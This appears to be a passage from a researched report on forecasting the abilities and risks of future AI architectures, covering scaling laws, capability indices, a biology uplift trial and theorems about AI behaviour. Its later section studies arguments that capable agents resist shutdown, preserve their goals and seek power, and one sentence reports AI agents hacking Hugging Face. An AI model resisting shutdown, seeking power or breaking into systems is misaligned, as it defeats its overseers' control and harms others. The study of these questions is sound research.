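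The researchers consider other errors more important, especially in how well they tuned the models. To test how sensitive their estimate was, they made the gap between the LSTM's and transformer's exponents 25% smaller and 25% larger while keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The total gain of 3,360 (from all improvements, including the transformer) then fell to 485 or rose to 35,860. When they kept the coefficient fixed instead, the range was 17 to 2.16 million, but this also changed the losses within the range they had measured. Changing the assumed floor made much less difference.

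The LSTM may have been tuned less well than the transformer. The researchers found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, whereas the field had spent many years learning to scale transformers well. They accept that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the exponent. Their LSTM also passed its error signal back through only 32 tokens at a time, a practice carried over from when datasets were much smaller.

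Scaling laws from small models have misled researchers before, even within one architecture. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues used scaling laws for transformers to recommend putting too much of any extra compute into larger models and too little into more data. Later studies traced the mistake to the small models they used, weights they had not counted, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

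Still, other estimates support the direction of the result. The researchers found that the transformer was about 8 times more efficient at the loss their small models reached easily, and estimated that it was about 77 times more efficient at 2017 compute budgets. Ho and colleagues had estimated 60 times from historical data, and Sanderson and colleagues (2025) estimated 20 to 50 times at around 10^19 FLOP. The advantage probably grew with scale over this range. Whether it continued to grow at the same rate up to 10^22 FLOP is much less certain.

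### What determines the exponent

Measurements on existing architectures can't settle whether the next one will share the transformer's exponent, so it would help to know where exponents come from. Liu and Gore propose in *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) that general mechanisms fix the exponents of today's language models, while details of data and architecture change only the coefficients. They present this as a hypothesis that needs more verification.

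The softmax function turns a model's raw scores for possible next tokens into probabilities. As training pushes the probabilities of the right tokens toward 1, the softmax shrinks the error signal, so each further step reduces loss by less. The part of the loss due to incomplete training then falls in proportion to training time to the power −1/3.

The size of the network limits loss in two other ways. A model has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so their representations overlap and interfere, which causes an error inversely proportional to the network's width. The layers of a transformer also seem to do similar work and average out each other's errors, which makes another part of the loss inversely proportional to depth.

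Liu and Gore derive the exponent for compute from these relations:

1. The number of weights N is about 12 × width² × depth. If width and depth grow in the best proportion, each grows as N^(1/3), so the loss due to limited size falls as N^(−1/3).
2. If a model sees new text at every step, the amount of data D grows in proportion to training time, and the loss due to incomplete training falls as D^(−1/3).
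3. Compute is about 6 × N × D. The best division therefore increases both N and D as C^(1/2), and the removable loss falls as C^(−1/6), an exponent of about 0.167.

They show that these exponents fit published results for the Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer families of transformers. In most of the fits, they fixed the exponents beforehand and adjusted only the coefficients. When they let the exponent for training time vary in four Pythia models, it came out between 0.31 and 0.37, close to the predicted 0.33. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* analyzes the Chinchilla results with a different fitting method and reports an exponent of 0.16 for compute.

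If Liu and Gore are right, forecasting becomes much easier for any new architecture to which their mechanisms apply, because one would only need to measure its coefficients. They expect mixture-of-experts models to keep the same exponents, but their evidence comes from ordinary transformers.

The argument depends on a softmax and on text in which the next token is fairly predictable. It seems reasonable to expect both to persist in language models. But a JEPA predicts an internal representation instead of token probabilities, so the softmax argument would not apply to its output. Its loss also measures a different quantity, so calculating a compute-equivalent gain over a language model would require testing both on the same tasks.

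The LSTM is a harder case for the theory. An LSTM language model also produces its predictions with a softmax, so at least one of the mechanisms should apply to it, yet its fitted exponent is only 0.067. Even the modern transformer's exponent in the same experiments, 0.093, is well below 0.167. Liu and Gore suggest that exponents depend on the data early in training, when a model's predictions are still spread over many tokens, and approach their fixed values later. The small models in the LSTM comparison may still have been in that early stage. If so, the two exponents might converge at larger scale, and the transformer's growing advantage would level off into a constant factor. But the LSTM's exponent might also stay lower. Training a very large LSTM could settle the question, but there is little commercial reason to do it.

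*On the origin of neural scaling laws* tests whether scaling laws depend on power laws in the training data. A common theory is that loss follows a power law because language does, with a few very frequent words and patterns that a model learns first and many rare ones that it learns later. The researchers trained small transformers to predict the next point in random walks through a network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, where each step goes to a randomly chosen neighbour. These data contain no power laws, but the loss still followed one as models and datasets grew.

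The data did affect the exponent for model size. The researchers trained transformers on texts of increasing complexity. For the simplest text, in which each token depended only on the one before, the exponent was 0.98. It fell to 0.55 for text from a one-layer transformer and to about 0.5 for text from a two-layer transformer and for real language. The exponent for the amount of data stayed near 0.5 throughout.

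They also found preliminary signs that the training method affects the exponent for model size. On real language, that exponent was about 0.35 with the standard way of setting initial weights and learning rates, and about 0.5 with a method that adjusts them differently as the network widens, though the experiments also differed in some other settings. If the result holds, developers could change an exponent without changing the architecture or the data, which would be hard to reconcile with a strict version of Liu and Gore's hypothesis. It would also strengthen the suspicion that tuning explains part of the LSTM's lower exponent.

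All of these models were transformers, so the study can't show how much of the result is due to that architecture and how much would occur in any neural network. But it gives forecasters a reason to remeasure the exponent after any large change in data or training, even if the architecture stays the same.

Given the xLSTM results, the best guess is that a design that replaces attention but keeps most of the transformer's other parts will have a similar scaling exponent. Forecasters should allow for a different exponent if the design differs from the transformer as much as the transformer did from the LSTM. No existing theory predicts a new architecture's coefficient, so even under the most favourable assumptions, someone has to build and test the architecture to find it.

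### Why small experiments can miss a better architecture

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* points out that an improvement whose advantage grows with scale may look modest, or even worse than existing methods, in a small experiment. The fitted laws for the LSTM and the transformer illustrate this. When extended to lower compute, they cross near 10^13 FLOP, and below that point the LSTM has the lower loss. The fits only begin at 10^16 FLOP, so this is not a reliable estimate of where the real models would cross, but a researcher who compared two such architectures below their crossing point would have chosen the one that does worse at larger scale.

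Similarly, transformers for images needed very large datasets to overtake older networks. Small tests can also make a new design look better than it is at larger scale, as they did with MiniMax's hybrid attention.

A new architecture is also at a disadvantage because nobody has yet learned how to train it well. According to the same researchers, people long believed that SGD, a simple optimiser, was inherently worse for training transformers than Adam, the usual choice, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap. An unfamiliar architecture may have many such settings to get right, so its first published results will probably understate what it can do.

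Researchers are more likely to identify an architecture that deserves a larger test if they compare architectures at several scales and look at how the gain changes. Under the fitted laws, the transformer's gain over the LSTM rises from 15 at 10^16 FLOP to 37 at 10^17, which a careful experiment could detect. But the comparison requires good tuning at every size, and the sensitivity tests show that the extrapolation remains uncertain even then, so it can't establish how good the architecture will be at the scale of the most advanced models.

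Because the larger test requires a lot of compute, the companies with the most compute are the most likely to discover that an architecture scales better, and they also gain the most from it. This is somewhat reassuring for safety, since a small group that invented such an architecture could neither confirm its advantage nor make much use of it without a great deal of hardware. An architecture that only has a lower coefficient, however, would benefit everyone, including people whose models stay below any legal threshold set in training compute.

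An architecture whose advantage grows with scale could considerably shorten the useful warning time for safety researchers outside the large companies. Its design might be public for years, in a paper reporting ordinary results from a small model, before anyone had a reason to prepare safeguards for it. Evidence of its importance would come from a large training run inside a company, which might not publish the results.

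## How much does a scaling trend say about what a system could do, and what harm it could cause?

A forecaster who has predicted a model's loss still doesn't know whether the model could break into a computer or help someone make a weapon. To estimate risk from a training budget, they have to predict loss from compute, performance on tasks from loss, and harm from performance. Architecture affects the first step because scaling exponents can differ between designs. In the later steps, the training data, post-training and the people who use the system can all matter more than architecture.

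### From loss to tasks

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed in 2025 that language models trained on the same text have matching abilities if they have the same loss, even if they differ in size, training settings, architecture or the way they split text into tokens. If this holds for a new architecture, a forecaster could measure a model's loss and estimate its abilities from those of transformers with the same loss and training data.

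The correspondence between loss and abilities breaks down when models are trained on different data. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports that models trained with equal compute on different data had different scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Average loss can hide such differences because it gives every token the same importance. If one model is better at predicting names and another is better at predicting the steps of a calculation, their average losses could still be identical. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites 2023 work by Liu and colleagues in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially on tasks. A new paradigm could well involve new training data, and then a system's loss would be a poor guide to its abilities even if its architecture were familiar.

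Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They concluded that such abilities can't be predicted simply by extrapolating from smaller models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, describes early research on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, that measured how steadily performance on a task improved with scale and how far it improved in a sudden breakthrough. If dangerous abilities emerge in this way, a developer could train a series of harmless models and then find that the next one is dangerous.

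Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that much of the suddenness came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, a model that gets each token right half the time will answer correctly about 0.1% of the time. At 70% per token, it succeeds 3% of the time, at 90% it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. The underlying skill improves steadily, but the test score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A forecaster who tracked accuracy per token would have anticipated the rise.

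This helps with prediction, but the threshold can still be real. A program for breaking into a computer usually fails if a tenth of it is wrong, so the potential for harm can rise as suddenly as the stricter score does.

*Small-Scale Experiments* notes that better metrics also leave some irregularity unexplained. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes how performance improves on some tasks as models grow, but levels off or gets worse on others. It trains a neural network to predict task performance from the losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network predicted accuracy 44% better on average than the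 usual method, which fits an S-shaped curve to average loss. Averaging the loss therefore discards some of the information that forecasters need.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes how Ruan and colleagues (2024) used public models' benchmark scores to infer an underlying scale of capability. A forecaster can use such a scale to predict performance on one task from performance on others, and to compare models from different families without comparing their losses. This could be valuable if the next architecture resembles LeCun's JEPA, whose loss measures a different quantity from a language model's. But a new system has no benchmark scores until someone builds and tests it.

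### Trends that ignore the design

Some forecasters extrapolate the abilities of the best available models over time, without using compute or loss. They don't need to know how any of the models work.

One such measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score based on nearly 40 benchmarks, which the research institute Epoch AI describes in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, so a single benchmark can't support a long trend. Epoch therefore links older and newer benchmarks through models tested on both.

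The arithmetic resembles that of school examinations with different questions each year. For a related index of mathematical ability, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the probability that a model answers a question correctly as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model has an even chance. Epoch estimates all these numbers together and then stretches the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150, to match the ECI. A point is therefore a twentieth of the distance between those two models.

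*General capability*, a forum post, compares the ECI to IQ. Modelling assumptions determine the size of each interval, so a rise from 115 to 130 may not be the same increase in ability as a rise from 85 to 100. The post adds that people design benchmarks partly around the models available at the time. A straight-line trend in ECI scores therefore doesn't show that underlying ability is growing steadily, and no particular score marks where a model becomes dangerous.

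METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, uses a more concrete unit called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The tasks are mostly in software. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that METR originally estimated the horizon was doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. After METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones for its 2026 version, recent growth looked closer to tenfold a year.

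A time horizon is easier to relate to risk than an index score, because it can be compared with the time an expert would need to carry out a given attack. But the tasks used to measure it are a sample from one field. A model that succeeds half the time may also be too unreliable for some purposes, though it may still be useful to an attacker who can easily try many times.

### The break in 2024

Recent history gives some reason to doubt that capability trends will hold when developers change how they build AI, even though the trends don't depend on a model's design. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score grew 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the rates at about 8 points a year before and 15 after.

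Suppose a forecaster had used the older rate at the end of February 2024, when the best model was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 126.6. By early September 2026, two and a half years later, they would have expected 126.6 + 2.5 × 8, or about 147. Epoch's actual figure for that month is 167, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. (Epoch recalculates scores from time to time, so figures from different editions can differ by a few tenths.)

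The forecast is 20 points too low, which is the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 reached the level forecast for September 2026, about 17 months early. The old trend would not have reached 167 until 2029.

The old rate was uncertain. GPT-3.5 had the top score, 118.6, in March 2022. A forecaster who measured growth from then to Claude 3 Opus would have found only about 4 points a year. The higher estimate depends on older models, and Epoch warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The newer rate has been more accurate so far. Growth of 15 points a year from Gemini 3 Pro's score of 154 in November 2025 gives about 166 in September 2026.

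Epoch attributes much of the acceleration to reasoning models. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, it fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and tested how well each predicted later results. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index, the best fit was separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

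Comparing two OpenAI models gives a rough idea of how much of the gap reasoning explains. In April 2025, the company released GPT-4.1, which does not write out long workings, and o3, which does. The old trend implied a score of 135.6. GPT-4.1 scored 137.4, less than 2 points above the trend, and o3 scored 146.8, about 11 points above it. This suggests that reasoning accounted for more than four fifths of the gap at that time.

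The proportion is less clear in other comparisons. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct, another model that doesn't reason at length, scored 145.3 in September 2025, about 6 points above the old trend, although its uncertainty range runs from 139.5 to 152.5. The fitted break also comes five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, which makes the break harder to attribute to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* cautions that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single break. Reasoning models probably explain most of the gap, but Epoch can't fully separate their effect from the effects of heavier reinforcement learning and the extra compute models began using to answer questions, which arrived within the same few months.

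None of this required a new architecture. As with DeepSeek-R1, the improvement came from further training after the model had learned from text, so a scaling law for loss on text would not have predicted it. A forecaster who had known in February 2024 that the transformer would stay dominant could still have made the 20-point error.

The acceleration may also be limited to certain kinds of tasks. Epoch notes that the three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. The fourth measure, based on a benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. However, Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect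 a modest acceleration. If the gains are concentrated in tasks with checkable answers, a single index will overstate progress towards some dangers, such as those that depend on laboratory work, and may understate progress towards hacking.

Estimates of the break also vary. Epoch finds that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. That would raise growth from 3.3-fold a year to about fivefold, well short of tenfold. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute and can no longer grow faster than total compute. The ECI showed no such slowdown by September 2026.

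### From ability to harm

Even with a perfect forecast of a system's test scores, we would still have to work out what harm the system could cause. Biology is the best field for studying how scores relate to harm, because language models already outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge and researchers have run a large experiment on what people can do with the models' help.

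For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked in a real laboratory without human guidance, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

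The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four participants with AI models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three. Neither this difference nor any difference on an individual task was statistically significant. The largest difference on a single task was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in growing cells was larger and statistically significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%.

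The models did seem to help people make progress. The AI group grew cells successfully about six days earlier, and a larger share of its members completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis planned after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit.

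Part of the explanation is that the participants couldn't use the information the models could provide. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and that some laboratory skills are easier to learn from a demonstration. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. But when participants asked for help with assembling DNA, the models also often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so the written benchmarks had partly overstated the models' ability.

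The trial can't rule out a substantial effect on the main outcome. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a panel of experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks.

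The conditions also differed from those of a real attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to acquire materials, which removed obstacles an attacker would face. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, couldn't work on the tasks outside the sessions, and used models that are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The upper figure of 2.62 bounds the average effect of those models on such novices and tasks, and can't be applied to newer systems that control laboratory equipment or to more skilled users.

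How much harm a model could cause depends less on its architecture than on how it acts and what its output must pass through before it affects the world. A chatbot that advises a novice can do harm only if that person acts on the advice. OpenAI's agents needed no such intermediary when they hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because they could act directly on computers. Two systems with the same score on the same index could therefore pose very different risks.

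### Bounding the compute for an unspecified design

Ajeya Cotra tried to forecast large effects on the world from compute without predicting any of the steps between. Her *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) presented biological anchors, a method she developed for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She wanted to forecast transformative AI, meaning software that would make the economy grow ten times as fast, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. She explained the method in an interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021).

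Her calculation starts from the human brain, the one system known to have general intelligence:

1. She took 10^15 FLOP per second as the central estimate for running something equivalent to a brain. This assumes that each connection between neurons fires about once a second and does the work of one to ten operations each time, and that activity inside the neurons adds relatively little.
2. Human designs are usually less efficient than biological ones at first, so her median estimate was that a transformative model in 2020 would have to be ten times larger.
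3. She used trends in machine learning to estimate how much compute it would take to train a model of that size. Three versions of this step gave figures from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP.
4. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much compute, given trends in spending, chip prices and the efficiency of algorithms.

Three further anchors extended the range on either side. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors* explains that the most demanding one estimates the computation done by every animal with neurons since the first ones evolved. Together, the possible requirements covered 22 orders of magnitude. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra also gave a 10% probability that all the anchors were well below the compute needed. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* summarises the resulting forecast as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50%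 by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

The middle anchors assume a large trained network, but the eventual system doesn't have to be one. If developers find a design that needs less compute, transformative AI will arrive earlier. Cotra told Filan that this could happen, for example through a collection of specialised models, but that a shortage of data or suitable training environments could delay transformative AI. The anchors are therefore best understood as a soft upper bound on the compute required. If the assumptions hold, this bound gives a date by which people should expect to need safeguards, though they could need them sooner.

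In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected using the brain's computation to forecast when AGI will arrive. He argued that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need given that knowledge. Forecasters can chart the first, but the second is hard to measure and almost nothing is known about the third. He expected researchers to find an "algorithmically different approach" long before 2050, because they are always looking for methods that need less computing power. The amount of computation the brain uses would then be no more relevant to the forecast than the 20 watts of power it uses.

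He also doubted the bound was valid, because it assumes that the described route would work at all. He suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4.

Yudkowsky proposed a test of how Cotra's model treated progress in algorithms. If better algorithms halve the compute required every two to three years, he wrote, then methods from before the transformer should be able to match GPT-2, a transformer from 2019, with about twice the compute. Later estimates support his scepticism. They all put the transformer's advantage over the LSTM far above a factor of two, so a steady rate of improvement described this change in architecture poorly.

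According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a later version of her model, came close on spending and chip prices. Their main error was expecting algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, when it improved about threefold. Cotra had relied mostly on one study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed halved every 16 months, and had then assumed slower progress for a transformative model. She had written that she spent less time on this part than on any other main component.

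As a result, the models used a growth rate of 3.6-fold a year for effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with how efficiently it is used. The actual rate was 10.7-fold. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020. If a transformative model needed the equivalent of 10^35 FLOP at 2020 efficiency, reaching it would take nearly 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one. At the faster rate, a requirement a thousand times larger would add only three years. The uncertainty about the brain, which attracted much of the criticism, therefore mattered less than the assumption about algorithms.

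With the corrected growth rates, Davidson's model predicts AGI in about 2030. Astral Codex Ten takes this as evidence that the method was sound and one estimate was badly wrong. This seems to overrate the method as a way of setting dates. The corrected date depends as heavily on the threefold rate as the original date did on the old rate, and the threefold rate, like the eight-month halving, could slow if there is no other advance like the transformer.

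Yudkowsky's record is also mixed. Astral Codex Ten says that the paradigm shift he predicted has not happened, and that the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 was too small a change to count. Models built from large trained networks have also improved far beyond GPT-4, although recent ones rely on reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning, which his prediction of a standstill did not cover. But he had said that Cotra's forecast would still be wrong if AGI came early through familiar methods, and he looks right about the direction of her error. Nobody can check the compute bound itself yet, because the economy is not doubling every two and a half years.

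Cotra has since moved her expectations earlier, and even short-range forecasts have proved difficult. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her January predictions about software engineering in 2026 already felt much too conservative, with ten months left in the year. She now works at METR, whose measurements have partly replaced the brain as an anchor. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the original AI Futures Model used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an AI would need before a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI tools. This ties the requirement to what existing systems can do, which is easier to check than an analogy with the brain, but it also makes the forecast depend on a trend that changed pace in 2024.

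## What can be proved about any capable system, whatever its architecture?

A forecast based on a trend can fail when the trend changes pace, as capability trends did in 2024. A mathematical proof covers every system that meets its assumptions, including systems nobody has designed yet. Researchers have proved several results about AI without mentioning architecture. Most of these show that a problem can occur, or must occur at a certain rate. Proofs that harm will stay below some level are rarer, and their assumptions are hard to meet without choosing a design.

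### Why agents with different goals might act alike

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that one can predict some of an intelligent agent's behaviour without knowing its final goal. An agent whose goal is to calculate as many digits of π as possible will calculate more of them if it has more computers and nobody switches it off or changes its goal. The same is true of an agent whose goal is to make paperclips. Omohundro and Bostrom therefore expected agents with very different final goals to try to survive, keep their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom called this the instrumental convergence thesis. He later used it to argue that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence, because humans could threaten its plans and are made of matter it could use.

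*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of the thesis for Markov decision processes, which are simple models that list an environment's possible states, the actions available in each, and where each action leads. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

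For example, suppose a robot can either let its operator switch it off or stay on and then move permanently to the workshop or the garden. Its reward depends only on which of these three states it ends up in. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the states, and each state gets the highest reward in two of them. Staying on is therefore the best first move for four of the six reward functions. If the robot could choose among ten places instead of two, staying on would be best for ten elevenths of the reward functions.

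The general theorem covers every way of reassigning any given reward function's rewards among the states. Under certain conditions on the environment, if the options one action leads to include a copy of those another action leads to, the first action is optimal for at least as many of these reassignments as the second. Turner and colleagues mean this when they write that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

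They define the power of a state s as the average, over many reward functions, of the best the agent can do from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent receives whatever it does next. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If the robot's rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the power of "off" is 1/2, the average of one such number, and the power of being on with both rooms available is 2/3, the average of the larger of two.

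Turner and colleagues apply the theory to the video game Pac-Man. Dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leads to thousands of possibilities. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward should therefore avoid immediate death, even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's real score.

The theorem applies to an agent of any architecture if it acts optimally in an environment with the right structure. Trained agents are rarely optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli extended the result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). Their version requires only that the decision-maker be retargetable, which roughly means that changing some setting, such as its goal, can redirect it towards different outcomes. Any method that chooses by the expected utility of outcomes qualifies.

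### From keeping options open to taking over

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others. They write that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking, as they define it, takes power from other agents. Keeping options open can also be harmless. For example, most reward functions would lead a household robot to avoid immediately breaking a vase, because breaking it leaves fewer options.

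In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random sample from all possible desires. Given two options, such an agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. With more options, or a series of decisions, it is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires or allow more choices later. The last of these biases agrees with Turner and colleagues' result. But Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources.

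He uses Russian roulette to show how a bias towards having more choices later differs from a wish to survive. The agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives the round, it faces the same choice again. Because playing can lead to more choices, an agent with random desires will probably play.

Gallow adds that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. His own general lower bound is modest. If each option has distinct consequences, an agent with random desires chooses any given one of n options with a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1), which is 25% for three options. This bound applies equally to harmless and harmful options.

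Gallow finds goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even that item, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim than the theorems provide, namely that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he notes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

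He also shows how much the theorem depends on how people describe the environment. Suppose a designer replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, most reward functions favour entering it. In the robot example, if three harmless states replaced "off", the highest reward would be in one of them in three fifths of cases and in one of the rooms in the other two fifths. If the theorem describes real agents, designers could apparently make them safe by offering them Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland as one dull outcome, counting states is a poor way to predict its behaviour, which also undermines the original argument about shutdown.

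Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it actually has, however many rearrangements of them would lead it to act differently. Genes and upbringing can make a person far more likely to value helping an old lady across the street than robbing her, and training could likewise make some values far more likely than others in an AI system. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good reward functions, but reply that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

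Thorstad thinks modern language models make badly misdirected goals less likely because they understand what people mean. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. But a model's answer to a question is weak evidence about what an agent will do during a long task.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks the claim may have little predictive value because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. He thinks it is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. If he is right, the argument is weak for most systems but stronger for the few that would be most dangerous.

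Turner now criticises his own approach. In an online debate, another researcher objected that the optimal policy in anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and need infinite compute, so it is a poor guide to real agents. Turner replied that an agent doesn't have to be optimal to notice that most goals go better if it stays on. He later wrote that his opponent had been right and that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. He also now rejects the idea that a reward function specifies a trained agent's goal. Reward changes the network during training, and the network may end up pursuing something else, or no goal consistently. His 2022 thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, limits the power-seeking prediction to cases where learned policies optimise the reward they were trained on. He still thinks the theorems may be informative about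 a system that plans using an internal measure of how desirable outcomes are.

These results are counts of goals, and converting them to probabilities requires knowing how likely training is to produce each goal. The robot will stay on with a probability of two thirds if all six reward functions are equally likely, but a developer who trains it to accept shutdown is trying to make the reward functions that favor shutdown more likely than the others. How well that works depends on the training method and perhaps on the architecture. Without that information, the theorems give a reason not to assume that a capable, goal-directed agent will accept shutdown, but they don't quantify the risk. Whether trained systems have behaved as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted is an empirical question.

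### Errors that follow from the training data

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala proved a lower bound on how often certain language models hallucinate, that is, produce plausible but false statements. The bound depends on the training data and on how well the model's probabilities match reality.

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) uses this comparison to explain calibration in language models. Of the statements to which a calibrated model gives a certain probability, that proportion should be true.

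The argument works roughly as follows:

1. Suppose 1,000 training documents each state one fact, and 200 of these facts appear in only one document. A standard statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, then implies that about 20% of new documents from the same source would state facts that are missing from the training data.
2. A calibrated model has to allow for these missing facts, so about 20% of what it generates will be statements that it has not seen.
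3. The model can't tell which unseen statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. Nearly all of that 20% will therefore be false.

In general:

error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

According to *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, the corrections are negligible for realistic amounts of data. So if 20% of a class of facts appear once in the training data, a calibrated base model (one that has only learned to predict text) will get at least about 20% of its statements about that class wrong.

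The proof covers arbitrary facts, meaning facts that a model can't work out from anything else. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the year *The Shining* came out, 1977, which a model has to learn from its data. The bound doesn't apply to facts that follow from rules, such as the sum of two large numbers, because a model that has learned the rule can get a new sum right.

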